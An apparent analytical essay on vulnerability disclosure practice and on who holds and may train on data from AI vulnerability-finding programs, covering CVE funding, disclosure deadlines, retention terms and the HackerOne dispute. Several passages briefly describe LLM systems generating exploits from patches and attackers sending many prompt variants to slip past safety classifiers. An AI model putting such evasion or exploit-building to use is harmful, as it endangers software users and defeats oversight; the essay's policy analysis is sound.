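NIST can no longer enrich every record in the National Vulnerability Database with analysis such as severity scores. Submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities*. Since 15 April 2026, NIST has enriched only records that meet its priority criteria, such as flaws that attackers are known to be using. It still lists the others but doesn't schedule them for analysis. The Hacker News (2026) reported that NIST also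 stopped routinely adding its own severity score where the numbering authority had already given one, and set aside most of the backlog from before March. In August, NIST asked the public how it should modernize the database (Edwards, 2026, *NIST Seeks Input on National Vulnerability Database Modernization*).

The growth in submissions began well before Glasswing, so Anthropic's program did not cause the problem. But the timing affects who has the best data, because the public database is adding independent assessments to a smaller share of flaws while AI companies are paying experts to assess thousands of findings and keeping many of the results.

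### The funding scare of 2025

The US government has paid for the CVE program since it began, in recent years through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). On 15 April 2025, it became public that MITRE's contract would expire the next day with no renewal in place. CISA extended it that night. The Stack reported that the extension was for only 11 months, and that a member of the program's board had already announced a nonprofit CVE Foundation to take over the work.

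CISA disputed the common account. Matt Hartman, then its acting head of cybersecurity, wrote that there had been no funding issue, only a contract administration problem that the agency resolved before the contract lapsed. Outsiders have had trouble judging this. *CVE at a Crossroads* (Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek, 2025) notes that even the program's annual budget is not public.

Whatever the cause, the scare showed how much the CVE program depended on a single funder. Leiserson and colleagues feared that if governments and companies stopped trusting it, several numbering systems would compete and defenders would again have to translate between them. They proposed a Global Vulnerability Catalog with several funders and an international board. It would keep the existing numbers and records, and national or regional databases would add their own services. The European Union's vulnerability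 database already builds on CVE numbers in this way.

By late 2026 the CVE program looked more secure. CISA and MITRE had renegotiated the contract, and the program appeared to have moved to a protected line in CISA's budget (Brumfield, *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis*). CISA has rejected proposals for private control, arguing that private organizations would face conflicts of interest. Supporters in Congress planned an amendment to write CISA's role into law (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program*). In August, officials warned that rigid rules could make the program less able to adapt (DiMolfetta, 2026, *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*).

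Europe has gained influence inside the CVE program instead of building a rival to it. By August 2026, ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, supervised 20 numbering authorities, eight of which MITRE had previously overseen (Bada, 2026, *Comment l'ENISA est devenue un pivot du programme CVE en neuf mois*).

The quality of the records remains a problem. In September, CISA published a plan for a "Quality Era". Starks (2026), in *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program*, found that experts supported the plan in principle but had doubts about the details. One of them, Tom Alrich, said that a growing share of new records lack a machine-readable identifier for the affected software. Without one, a company's tools cannot reliably detect whether the company uses that software.

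### Exploit code in the open

Exploits became public in a different way, through mailing lists. Scott Chasin started Bugtraq in 1993, when many researchers complained that software companies ignored private reports. Subscribers posted the details of flaws, often with working code, partly to force companies to act. In 2002, Len Rose and John Cartwright started another list, Full Disclosure, for people who wanted less moderation.

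Other projects made the code easier to find and use. HD Moore released Metasploit in 2003 as a common framework for building and running exploits, so that security testers did not have to write each one from scratch. Exploit-DB grew out of an older archive called milw0rm, and the training company Offensive Security took it over in 2009. The site lists exploits in a searchable database, with CVE numbers where they exist. Anyone can read it, including students, company security teams and criminals.

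Microsoft's Scott Culp condemned this culture in the essay *It's Time to End Information Anarchy* (2001), blaming published exploit code for helping people write that year's computer worms, which spread from machine to machine without human help. The security writer Bruce Schneier replied that companies had little reason to fix flaws before researchers began publishing them, and that secrecy mainly protected the companies' reputations.

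The Slammer worm of January 2003 supported both views. It infected about 75,000 computers, most of them within ten minutes. David Litchfield, who had found the flaw, recognized code in the worm from a demonstration he had published. But Microsoft had released a patch six months earlier, and the worm could spread only because so many people had not installed it.

The same dispute continues over more recent tools. In IBM's *When offensive security knowledge becomes AI training data*, Patrick Fussell, who runs the company's team of simulated attackers, mentions Mimikatz, a program known for extracting Windows passwords. State-backed attackers adopted it almost as soon as it appeared. Critics of publication say such releases let less skilled attackers do more damage. Supporters answer that defenders need the same tools to test their systems, and that capable attackers would secretly develop the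 methods anyway. Fussell thinks sharing among professionals has usually done more good than harm, if people consider who will read what they publish.

Studies of how disclosure affects attacks and repairs give each side some support. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, found that a company's probability of releasing a patch at any given moment rose nearly two and a half times once the flaw was public. Mitra and Ransbotham (2015), in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, used alerts from companies' intrusion detection systems to compare fully disclosed flaws with flaws disclosed through a more limited channel. Full disclosure made attacks start sooner and reach more of the potential targets, but it did not change their total volume.

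Both studies are observational, and neither separates the effect of exploit code from that of other published details. Together, they suggest that disclosure speeds up both attackers and defenders. Whether disclosure helps depends on how quickly a patch can reach users.

Working exploit code was also scarce. *Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines* (Householder et al., 2020) estimated that only about 4% of CVE records had a public exploit within a year. An attacker still had to do skilled work to exploit most known flaws, which limited the harm from a fully public catalogue.

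Restrictions on the use of published exploits were rare. One of the few came from GitHub, the code-hosting site that Microsoft owns. In March 2021, it removed a researcher's demonstration of an attack on Microsoft's Exchange mail server while criminals were exploiting the same flaws. Many researchers objected, and GitHub then adopted a policy that allows exploit code for research but lets the company restrict access to code contributing to an ongoing attack.

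### Why a patch gives the flaw away

A researcher who publishes nothing still cannot keep a flaw secret once a patch is released, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of the program, see what changed and work out why. Users who have not yet installed the patch are then at risk from people who have studied it.

Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues showed in *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation Is Possible* (2008) that a computer could do much of this work. Their system compared a program before and after a patch, looked for a safety check that the patch had added, and calculated an input that the check would reject. That input could trigger the flaw in the old version, which lacked the check. The method worked for five Microsoft programs and took minutes. It depended on the patch adding a check of the right kind, and some of the inputs it produced would count only as proofs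 of concept under the definitions used here.

The result was still a problem for Microsoft, whose update service delivered patches to different computers at different times. The first people to receive a patch could in principle attack those still waiting for it. Brumley and colleagues considered sending out encrypted patches, then releasing the key to everyone at once. That would not help much with open-source software, because the fix is normally visible in the public code, sometimes before users can install a finished release.

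Language models have made the method much more general. In August 2025, the researchers Efi Weiss and Nahman Khayet described a system that read public advisories and patches and produced working exploits for more than ten known flaws, taking about 15 minutes and one dollar for each. Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) tested a similar idea on a larger scale in *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits*. Their system reproduced 428 of 841 flaws (51%) at an average cost of $2.77 per flaw.

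For comparison, *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) cites a 2017 estimate that turning a vulnerability into an exploit took about three weeks on average. That estimate comes from professionals developing exploits for flaws they had found, whereas the AI systems started from flaws that somebody else had already described and fixed. A demonstration that works in a test environment can also be far from a reliable attack on a real company. But the cost of getting from a patch to a demonstration has clearly fallen sharply, and both AI measurements used models well behind those of late 2026.

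Installing patches has not sped up as much. Murphy and Stone cite a 2025 British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks. An attacker who needs 15 minutes may therefore be able to target most of those businesses for some time.

This also limits what keeping program data secret can achieve. If a laboratory keeps its proof of concept private but the maintainer publishes the patch, other people can often use the patch to write their own with little effort. Secrecy matters most before the patch is published, and for flaws that are hard to exploit even with the patch.

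### Deadlines as the main control

Because the fix was impossible to hide and the exploit was hard to contain, the practical question became how long a finder should keep quiet. A company that receives a private report may put off the repair, particularly if nobody else knows about the flaw. A finder who publishes immediately exposes users who have no way to protect themselves. A deadline gives the company time to write a patch and a reason not to delay, because the finder will publish when it expires even if no patch exists.

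The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which passes reports between researchers and companies, adopted a 45-day deadline for publishing flaws in 2000. Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for flaws in widely used software, began with a 90-day deadline in 2014. In January 2015 it published a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft's scheduled patch, although Microsoft had asked it to wait. The following month Google added a 14-day extension for such cases but kept the deadline.

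According to Google's figures, the average time companies took to fix a flaw Project Zero reported fell from about 80 days in 2018 to 52 days in 2021. The deadline probably contributed, although companies also improved their update systems during those years. Ninety days became the industry's usual deadline, including for Anthropic's reports through the end of 2026.

Anthropic has chosen much shorter periods for 2027. The table compares Project Zero's policy since 2021 with Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*.

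| | Project Zero | Anthropic, for reports from 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical and high severity | 90 days | 30 days |
| Other flaws | 90 days | 45 days |
| Possible extension | 14 days | 14 days |
| Flaws already used in attacks | 7 days, with a possible 3 more | 7 days, with a possible 7 more |
| Wait after a patch before full technical details | 30 days, if the patch meets the deadline | Usually 30 days |

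Under Anthropic's policy, if a patch arrives before the deadline, Anthropic publishes limited information early and usually releases the full technical details 30 days later, to give users time to install the patch. It may shorten this delay if the details are already public, or lengthen it if the patch is unusually hard to deploy. If a maintainer does not respond within 15 days, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator, and then publishes when the normal deadline expires.

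Shorter deadlines make sense if other people are likely to find the same flaw soon, because each extra week of secrecy protects users less when an attacker may already have it. But shorter deadlines don't add maintainers to fix the flaws. By November 2026, maintainers had patched only about one in eight of the findings Anthropic had reported. Many of the rest were recent or minor, and Anthropic can make exceptions, but if it had applied the new deadlines strictly to that backlog, it would have published details of many unpatched flaws. Anthropic's two-week average for fixing serious flaws doesn't remove this concern, because it can include only flaws that have been fixed.

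All these deadlines also start when the finder sends the report, so they put pressure on the maintainer and almost none on the finder, who may have known about the flaw for months. That wait hardly mattered when one researcher found a few flaws a year, but it matters more when a laboratory has hundreds that no deadline covers yet. Anthropic promises to notify maintainers as soon as possible, but it still has a backlog of confirmed flaws to report.

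### Do AI services leak embargoed flaws?

AI raised a new problem for people keeping these secrets. On 28 April 2026, Jeremy Stanley, who works on open-source projects, wrote to oss-security, a public mailing list on open-source security. Maintainers were using AI services to write patches and advisories for flaws still under embargo. Stanley asked whether, if the companies behind these services trained on the conversations, another user could get the flaw out of the model before the embargo ended. Stanley was tempted to stop using embargoes for any flaw found with AI, assuming that other people could easily find it too.

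Dahlman (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, replied the same day that training is too slow for leaks through a model's weights to be the main danger. A flaw can leak this way during an embargo only if the developer collects the conversation, trains on it and releases the new model before the embargo ends. The closed lists connected with oss-security allow at most 14 days of secrecy, far less time than it takes to train a large model. Dahlman thought even 90 days was probably too short for such leaks to be a primary concern.

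The argument is sound for the case Stanley described, but it depends on a delay that developers can shorten. A company that regularly gave an existing model a little more training on recent conversations would need much less time than one that trained a new model from scratch. The argument also fails for flaws that remain unfixed long after the deadline. And it covers only whether a model will repeat a particular secret, not what the model learns about finding similar flaws, which remains useful after the embargo ends.

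Dahlman considered other risks more immediate. Some AI coding tools can read files on a developer's computer without asking, and anyone who receives an embargoed report might leak it. Dahlman also noted that many AI companies collect non-business customers' conversations for training by default. A flaw that a small model can find on a home computer is likely to be rediscovered quickly, Dahlman said, but one that took Anthropic tens of thousands of dollars of computing to find is not.

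By May, the discussion had moved from training to rediscovery. Alan Coopersmith of Oracle pointed to maintainers of the Linux kernel and of several internet name servers who seemed to share Stanley's view. Jacob Bachmeyer argued that embargoes also have a drawback, since working in secret can delay the patch. If an attacker can run the same tool and find the same flaw, maintainers may gain nothing from that delay. ROI AI (2026), a company posting in the same thread, objected that public reports put maintainers under more pressure and give attackers a guide. Bachmeyer suspected that its messages were machine-written advertising, but the objection is reasonable, because an attacker who has to search for a flaw has more work to do than one who can read a report of it.

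The participants offered experience and judgement, not measurements. Knowing how often flaws are rediscovered would help settle the matter, because the rate determines how much protection an embargo gives. Calif and Wiz both found the same flaw in PHP, but one documented case is little evidence of the rate.

### Sharing in smaller circles

Fussell expects researchers to respond to AI by publishing less. Public articles, code and conference talks can become training data, and a model can then help people use a technique that once took years of experience. Fussell argues that an attacker who read about a new method used to have to set up a laboratory, make mistakes and practice. This gave defenders time to prepare, but that time is shrinking.

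Fussell therefore predicts that basic material will stay public but the most advanced work will move to private channels whose members trust each other to keep it out of the next model. Fussell sees early signs of this in speakers who describe a technique without releasing all the code, and in tools that go only to known testers.

These are a practitioner's impressions, and Fussell gives no figures showing that publication has fallen. Closed sharing would also benefit established firms such as IBM, which already belong to the private groups where research is shared. Fussell acknowledges the harm to newcomers, who in the past learned from public material, and to defenders who rely on public research to detect attacks. A private channel keeps data out of training only if its members don't enter it into AI services that train on conversations.

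### Which lessons carry over to training

Embargoes are the existing practice that is easiest to apply to data from AI vulnerability-finding programs. A trajectory or proof of concept for an unpatched flaw is dangerous for the same reason as an ordinary vulnerability report, so it can likewise be restricted to people who need it until a patch exists and users have had time to install it. A developer could also exclude each record from training until then. This would address the risk that a model repeats details of an unpatched flaw, and the developer would lose little because it could use the record later.

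The rule would not limit what the model learns in general. Deadlines work because most of the danger in a specific flaw fades as people install the patch. The skill a model gains from thousands of examples does not fade that way and can apply to software nobody has examined yet, so waiting 30 or 90 days only postpones when the model gains that skill.

When a researcher published a flaw, the company also had a reason to fix it and users could protect themselves. Privately training a model on the same record does neither, so any defensive benefit has to come later, from using the improved model for defense. Arguments for open disclosure therefore do not automatically justify training on the same information.

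The older rules seldom governed what people could do with information once they had it. Among the exceptions, members of the closed list for Linux distributions may use its reports only to get flaws fixed for their own users, and bug bounty companies such as HackerOne set contractual terms for the data they handle. Laws that require manufacturers to report certain flaws to the authorities create another channel for this information. But the public catalogue and the exploit archives were open to everyone, and the CVE license shows how hard it would be to add restrictions later, so any restriction on training would have to be in place before the data leaves its first holder.

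Of all the program data, history offers the least guidance on trajectories, the logs of an AI agent's attempts. Human researchers' dead ends and abandoned ideas mostly stayed in their heads or private notes, so nobody needed a policy for them. An agent's attempts can be saved automatically and in full. The existing disclosure rules for reports, exploits and patches do not cover who may keep these logs or train on them, so that depends on what the laboratories and their customers have agreed.

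## Who holds the data now, and what have they promised?

Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, a business that scans its own code with Claude keeps all rights to what it submits and owns the responses it gets back. Anthropic signs over any rights it may have in those responses. It also "may not train models on Customer Content", which includes both the submissions and the responses. Some customers have terms beyond these standard ones. A company that wants restricted models may have to accept additional conditions, according to Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, and the Glasswing partners signed agreements of their own.

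### What owning the output is worth

A company that runs its own agent through Anthropic's API, the interface that lets programs call the model, sends in each file and test result and gets each action back. It can save all of this as a trajectory. Claude Security customers receive only the finished findings, so they have no trajectory to save.

Claude Security also collects customers' verdicts on its findings. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude Security*, a customer who dismisses a finding can mark it as a false positive, an accepted risk or a duplicate, and can add a note. The tool compares later scans with dismissed findings, so Anthropic has to keep the verdicts for the comparison to work. These verdicts are expert labels on real code, and the ban on training should cover them because customers submit them.

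It is less clear whether the ban on training covers the agent's hidden steps. The terms define outputs as responses to a customer's inputs, and lawyers could argue about whether a step the customer never sees is a response. Anthropic's terms for its strongest models also list "other data regarding Customer's use" separately from inputs and outputs, and the ban does not mention that data.

Owning an output also doesn't give a customer the right to train on it. Anthropic forbids customers to use its services "to build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models", unless it approves. Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which all develop AI models, took part in Glasswing. Under a clause like this, each could own thousands of trajectories about its own software and still have no right to train a rival to Claude on them. Customers may use their data to customize Claude through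 Anthropic's fine-tuning service, provided the training serves only that purpose.

The clause does not define "competing." A small model that sorts a company's own bug reports into real and false ones hardly competes with Claude, but a vulnerability scanner sold to other companies might. The clause also binds only customers. A maintainer who receives a report, or a stranger who reads the published version, has not agreed to it.

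If either side breaks its promise, the terms cap most damages at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months and exclude lost profits. Disputes go to arbitration, which is usually private, although either side can also seek an order to stop the breach. Anthropic can change the terms with 30 days' notice, but not retroactively, so a later change shouldn't weaken protections for data that customers submitted under the old terms.

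### Thirty days, with exceptions

Some business customers had zero data retention, meaning Anthropic did not store their prompts or the model's answers. Anthropic withdrew this for its strongest models on 9 June 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The two share one underlying model, but the safeguards that block offensive security work in Fable 5 are lifted in Mythos 5, which went to the Glasswing partners. Anthropic announced that it would keep all traffic on models of this class, which it calls covered models, for 30 days, including traffic through other companies' clouds. Anthropic's *Covered Models* listed six by November.

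The stated reason is that some attacks can be seen only by looking at many requests together. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt, hoping one will get past the safeguards.

By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open one through a controlled route, for example after an automated system has flagged it, and a tamper-proof log records every access. For customers of Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Agent Platform, the stored data stays in Amazon's or Google's cloud. However, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) requires security professionals who want fewer restrictions on Google's platform to turn on data sharing with Anthropic.

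Some data stays much longer than 30 days. The table combines the retention periods in Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* with the covered-model rule.

| What Anthropic keeps from business customers | For how long |
|---|---|
| Prompts and outputs of covered models | 30 days |
| Prompts and outputs that its classifiers flag as violating the usage policy | Up to 2 years |
| The classifiers' scores for those conversations | Up to 7 years |
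| Conversations that a user sends in as feedback | 5 years |

These exceptions probably matter more for security work than for most other uses. A misuse detector should flag a session in which a model builds a working exploit, so the logs most useful for training an attacker may also be the most likely to be kept for two years. How often legitimate defenders' logs are kept that long depends on how well the detectors recognize authorized work.

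The 30-day limit comes from the announcement and the help pages. The contract's clause on covered models sets no time limit. It lets Anthropic "retain and perform safety reviews on" customers' data and overrides earlier zero-retention deals. Customers have a general right to demand that Anthropic destroy their confidential information, but the clause takes precedence in a conflict, so Anthropic could probably refuse such a request while it still needed the data for a safety review.

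### What "non-safety-related" leaves open

In the June announcement, Anthropic promised not to use the retained data to train new Claude models "or for any non-safety-related purpose". That rules out ordinary product development but not uses that serve safety, some of which involve training a model.

The model most likely to be trained on the retained data is a misuse detector. Anthropic's classifiers are separate AI systems that stop the main model from responding when they detect misuse. Anthropic said the retained data would help it defend against new attacks and reduce false positives, which are harmless requests blocked by mistake. A common way to reduce false positives is to train the classifier on the examples it got wrong. For a cyber classifier, many of those examples would come from defenders doing legitimate work on vulnerabilities.

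The contract looks stricter than the announcement because it bars Anthropic from training "models" on customer content, not just "new Claude" models, and a classifier is a model. Anthropic could argue that training a classifier is part of the safety reviews that customers of covered models accept. Neither document makes clear whether this is allowed. An older version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* explicitly allowed the company to use flagged conversations for "training models for use by our Trust and Safety team".

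Training a detector on exploits is less worrying than training a general model on them. A detector classifies text and can't write an attack, so an attacker who stole it would gain fairly little. The risk would be greater if a safety team used the data to build an automated attacker. Anthropic used a program of that general kind to probe Fable 5's safeguards, and building a better one would ordinarily count as a safety purpose. The announcement doesn't suggest that Anthropic plans to train an automated attacker on customers' logs, but its wording would not prevent it.

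In September, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* made a simpler promise, stating that the company "has never trained on enterprise data without explicit permission, and never will". This drops the distinction between safety and other purposes, so the promise depends on how a customer gives permission.

*About the Development Partner Program* explains that an organization can choose to let Anthropic train on its sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming tool. Users can also share data without thinking about it. *Is my data used for model training?* says that clicking the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button stores the entire related conversation, and that Anthropic may train on it. An engineer who gives a thumbs-down to a wrong triage verdict could hand over the whole session, including the code under discussion and any exploit in it. Anthropic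 first removes the link to the user's and customer's identity, but that doesn't hide a vulnerability described in the text. Administrators of business plans can disable these buttons.

### Individual researchers have weaker protection

In October 2026 Anthropic reorganized access to its models for security work into three tiers. Defense Access is open to organizations and individuals, while Red Team Access and Specialized Access are for organizations only. Anthropic and the US government jointly review each new organization in depth for Specialized Access. Glasswing members move into that tier without a new review and keep their existing terms for the models they already use. All three tiers require data retention, except for organizations that already have an exemption for Fable or Mythos models.

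The individuals in the Defense tier include independent researchers, open-source maintainers and bug bounty hunters, who earn rewards for finding flaws in companies' software. They need a paid plan, but two of the paid plans, Pro and Max, are consumer products, which the commercial ban on training does not cover. Anthropic's privacy policy, as reproduced by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, lets the company train on users' inputs and outputs unless they opt out. Even if they do, Anthropic will use flagged conversations for "model improvement", with the stated aims of detecting harmful content, enforcing its policies and advancing safety research.

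A maintainer who checks a project with Mythos 5.1 on a Max plan may therefore be giving Anthropic training data by default, while a bank that uses the same model is not. This is uncertain because the June promise not to train new Claude models refers to "all traffic" on models of this class, although it appears in a passage about business customers, and the program may have extra terms for individuals. Maintainers' records are among the most important here because maintainers know about flaws in software that millions of others use. They are also less likely than a bank to have a lawyer read the terms.

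The October rules also allow a security firm to hold the data. With Anthropic's approval, the firm can use the model on its clients' systems and give them only a finished product, such as a report or repaired code, rather than the model's raw output. The firm is Anthropic's customer and owns the output under the standard terms, even though the software belongs to someone else. What the client can demand depends on its contract with the firm.

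### Moving the storage to the customer

The retention rule was unpopular with the companies Anthropic most wanted as customers. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reported that banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt the models under the rule, and that Microsoft had restricted its staff's use of them.

On 1 September Anthropic announced a replacement called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Customers who choose it can store the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys and access rules. Anthropic's automated systems still analyze a moving window of recent traffic for signs of misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberattacks or the use of stolen passwords. They send any warning to the customer, whose staff decide what to do. No Anthropic employee has to read the conversation.

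For data from vulnerability-finding programs, this would be a large change. The logs that describe unpatched flaws would sit with the company whose software has them, instead of at the laboratory that could train on them. The model still runs on machines that the customer does not control, though, so the customer has to trust that nobody copies the data on the way through. (Ways of checking such promises are a separate problem.)

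The claim in Willing's headline that Anthropic dropped the requirement goes too far. In November, Anthropic still listed 30-day retention as the default and said it would introduce the new system in phases. In the meantime, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero retention for their own internal work, though Anthropic may change or withdraw this option. Willing also warns buyers to ask what "zero retention" covers, since a provider can delete prompts and answers but keep metadata or safety signals. Even a safety signal from a vulnerability scan could reveal sensitive information. If it shows that a model built a working exploit for a company's product, anyone who reads it learns that the product has a serious flaw.

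### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI had announced a similar design two weeks earlier. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), zero data retention means the company does not keep an eligible customer's prompts or the model's responses after processing a request. OpenAI also promises not to train on enterprise customers' data unless they opt in. The new part, Private Safety Processing, looks for misuse across several interactions. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that it would send OpenAI only a narrowly defined safety signal. Customers who combine the system with zero retention must provide storage they control, and OpenAI reserves the right to exclude particular models from zero retention.

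OpenAI approves zero retention separately from access to Daybreak. An organization with access to GPT-6 Cyber, one of the specialized models in Daybreak Red, must also set up Private Safety Processing if its project uses zero retention. OpenAI's overview of Daybreak gives no storage period for participants without zero retention and has no clause on training, so participants have to rely on the company's general promise about enterprise data.

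Individual researchers are in much the same position as at Anthropic. They can apply for Daybreak Blue with an eligible paid plan, but the promise about "enterprise customer data" does not clearly cover them.

Daybreak's rules on use are stricter than its rules on data. Participants may work only on systems they own or have explicit permission to test. They may not resell access, build it into a product or use it to serve their own customers, for which OpenAI has a separate partner program. These rules limit how many organizations produce sensitive logs. But they control access to the model, so an approved company could still share a log it already has unless another agreement prohibits that.

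### The laboratories' own scans

All of these promises protect customers, but much of the data involves no customer. When Anthropic scans an open-source project on its own initiative, the project's maintainers may have no contract with the company. The ban on training in the commercial terms does not apply to these scans, because it covers only what customers submit and receive. The June promise does not apply either, because it concerns the data that Anthropic retains from people using its models.

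The gap covers tens of thousands of trajectories and the security firms' verdicts. Anthropic's disclosure policy does not close it, because a publication deadline does not limit how the finder uses its own logs before or after that date. The same gap exists for flaws that OpenAI's own researchers find, since OpenAI's promise about training also concerns customers' data.

The standard terms also do not determine who may train on maintainers' replies or the security firms' verdicts, because neither group is acting as a customer. The security firms are suppliers, and curl's maintainers were answering reports when they judged findings from Anthropic's scanner, not submitting prompts to a service they had bought.

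Customers cannot easily take over the search for vulnerabilities in public code under terms that would protect the data. Anthropic lets them use Claude Security only on code that they own and have the rights to scan, which excludes open-source projects outside their own codebases. Organizations with direct access to the models can do more, but the laboratories and the firms they pay still do most of the broad searching of public code.

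None of this is evidence that either company trains on its own scans. But a laboratory could have a good defensive reason to train on the verdicts, which its promises don't cover. Doing so could reduce a model's false alarms, which would save maintainers a lot of work.

### What Glasswing partners could share

Promises about training restrict the laboratory, but Glasswing at first restricted its partners too. According to Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Allows Glasswing Partners to Share Mythos-Based Findings*, the program initially barred them from sharing what they found using Mythos Preview. Anthropic told Reuters that Glasswing never had a specific nondisclosure agreement. It said the partners had asked for confidentiality at the outset and that their agreements with Anthropic included it.

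Both accounts can be true. A company that uses a new model to look for flaws in its own products has good reason to keep the results private. But a rule that protects each partner from the others also stops a partner from warning another company that uses the same faulty component.

In May 2026 Anthropic relaxed the rule to let partners share findings with one another and with outside companies, governments, the press and the public, according to ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws*. Security Boulevard reports that the change also covered tools and code that partners had developed with the model. Anthropic said it made the change because the program had matured and wider sharing would do more for defense.

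Lydia Zhang, president of the security company Ridge Security, found it "more believable" that Anthropic was responding to the launch of OpenAI's Daybreak. Daybreak had started the week before, but the timing also fits Anthropic's explanation. By then the partners had been working for over a month and had a growing number of findings about other people's software. Zhang's stronger objection is that partners may share at their own discretion, and no law or industry convention governs how they use that discretion. She also asked how outsiders could know which organizations had the same vulnerabilities.

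The change helped defenders but weakened control over training. While the findings stayed confidential, only Anthropic and the partner had them, and both had agreed to limits on what they could do. Once a partner publishes a finding, any developer can collect it, and the partner's contract does not bind that developer. The news reports describe the sharing of findings, tools and code but do not mention the agents' full logs. Partners may have little reason to publish the logs, since a maintainer fixing a flaw needs an explanation of it, not a record of every dead end.

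### The HackerOne dispute

Bug bounty platforms had to answer the same question about a much older collection of data. Companies use these platforms to pay outside researchers for valid reports of flaws in their systems. HackerOne, one of the largest, has collected such reports for over a decade. The CyberSec Guru, in *What Happened to HackerOne?*, cites the company's count of 46,947 submissions in March 2026, about a quarter of them valid. Those roughly 11,700 valid reports outnumber all the findings that security firms had assessed for Anthropic by November.

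In February 2026, HackerOne launched a service in which AI agents and human experts jointly test customers' systems. Researchers asked whether the company had trained the agents on their reports, which would mean they had helped build a system that might compete with them for rewards. HackerOne's marketing for a related product referred to "12+ years of real-world vulnerability data", which sounded to many researchers like the reports they had written.

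HackerOne's chief executive, Kara Sprague, has denied that the company trains generative AI on researchers' submissions or customers' confidential data, either itself or through third parties, according to SC Media's *HackerOne clarifies AI training stance amid researcher concerns*. Singh and Prins (2026), in *Responsible AI at HackerOne*, repeated the commitment in writing and added that Amazon and Anthropic, whose models HackerOne uses, must not store the data or train on it. After Anthropic introduced its retention rule in June, HackerOne could keep the promise about storage only by using Claude models that the rule doesn't cover or by obtaining an exemption.

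HackerOne does use reports as context for its AI system, Hai. According to the company's *Hai Security & Trust*, when a customer asks how its team dealt with similar flaws in the past, Hai finds the team's relevant reports and gives them to the model, which writes an answer and retains nothing. Hai can fetch only the reports that the person asking has permission to see. HackerOne gives this as a reason not to train on the reports, since each customer's permissions would be hard to enforce in a model trained on everyone's data.

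HackerOne's denial is clear about language models but less clear about other ways of learning from reports. The company says it has used older kinds of machine learning for many years to find patterns in data and classify vulnerabilities. That is hard to reconcile with Singh and Prins's broader statement that HackerOne does not use confidential data to improve "our models", unless "models" means only generative models or the older systems use only non-confidential data.

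Knowledge from reports can also reach an agent through people. The CyberSec Guru reports that HackerOne attributes its agents' methods to frameworks that experts developed, partly from experience with its research community, and not to reuse of confidential reports. Those experts may have learned a great deal from reading reports. Written procedures can pass such knowledge to an agent without training, as they did in the experiment by Dahiya and colleagues. A company can therefore keep its promise about training and still use years of researchers' work to improve its product.

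HackerOne's new terms for researchers took effect on 11 May 2026. According to The CyberSec Guru, a blog, they give the company rights over researchers' data to operate and develop its services. Developing services may cover much more than training a language model, and the blog advises researchers to ask what purposes the terms allow, how long HackerOne keeps the data and whether reports can shape its products in other ways.

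Two competing platforms, Bugcrowd and Intigriti, also told the press that their policies rule out training AI models on researchers' data. SC Media notes that both hold researchers responsible for the AI tools they use.

HackerOne says that if it ever trained on confidential data, it would do so only "with customer permission". The customer is the company that pays for the report. HackerOne makes no such commitment to ask the researcher who found and reported the flaw.

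## Can the data be kept out of training, and can outsiders check?

A laboratory can keep its original records out of a training run with ordinary data management if it labels them when it creates them. Keeping out everything derived from those records is much harder, and outsiders cannot reliably confirm that a laboratory has done either.

A company that promises not to train on program data may be claiming that it has a rule against doing so, that it has followed the rule, or that outsiders can verify this. The first claim is the easiest to support, because a published policy is enough. The second requires internal records of what went into each training run. The third is the hardest, because outsiders need evidence that doesn't depend on the company's honesty.

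### Controls inside the laboratory

The software that runs a vulnerability-finding agent can add a provenance tag to each log it writes. For the run that led to the wolfSSL flaw CVE-2026-5194, the tag would record the source (a scan by Anthropic with Mythos Preview), the target (the exact version of wolfSSL), the stage (search, triage or repair), the date the embargo ends, and the allowed uses (for example, fixing the flaw but not training). Tags keep people from accidentally using a file without knowing where it came from. They also provide a dated label that other systems can read, but they stop working when somebody copies the text without the tag.

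The field for allowed uses needs to cover testing as well as training. Records left out of training could still shape the released model if a developer used them to test ten versions and released the one with the best score.

Sorting logs after the fact is a poor substitute for tagging them at creation. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,435 attempts at hacking exercises by six models. It uses "provenance" to mean how an agent obtained the flag, not who may use the log, but its task of classifying finished logs is similar. AI judges labeled every step, and human experts settled unclear cases. Depending on the benchmark, only 62–87% of the recovered flags came from an exploit that the log confirmed. A simpler method, searching for keywords in the command that first revealed the flag, matched 28.2% of the confirmed exploits and 29.0% of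 the unsupported ones, so it hardly distinguished them. The same command can be routine analysis in one log and the decisive step in another. A laboratory searching untagged logs for offensive material would probably have the same trouble.

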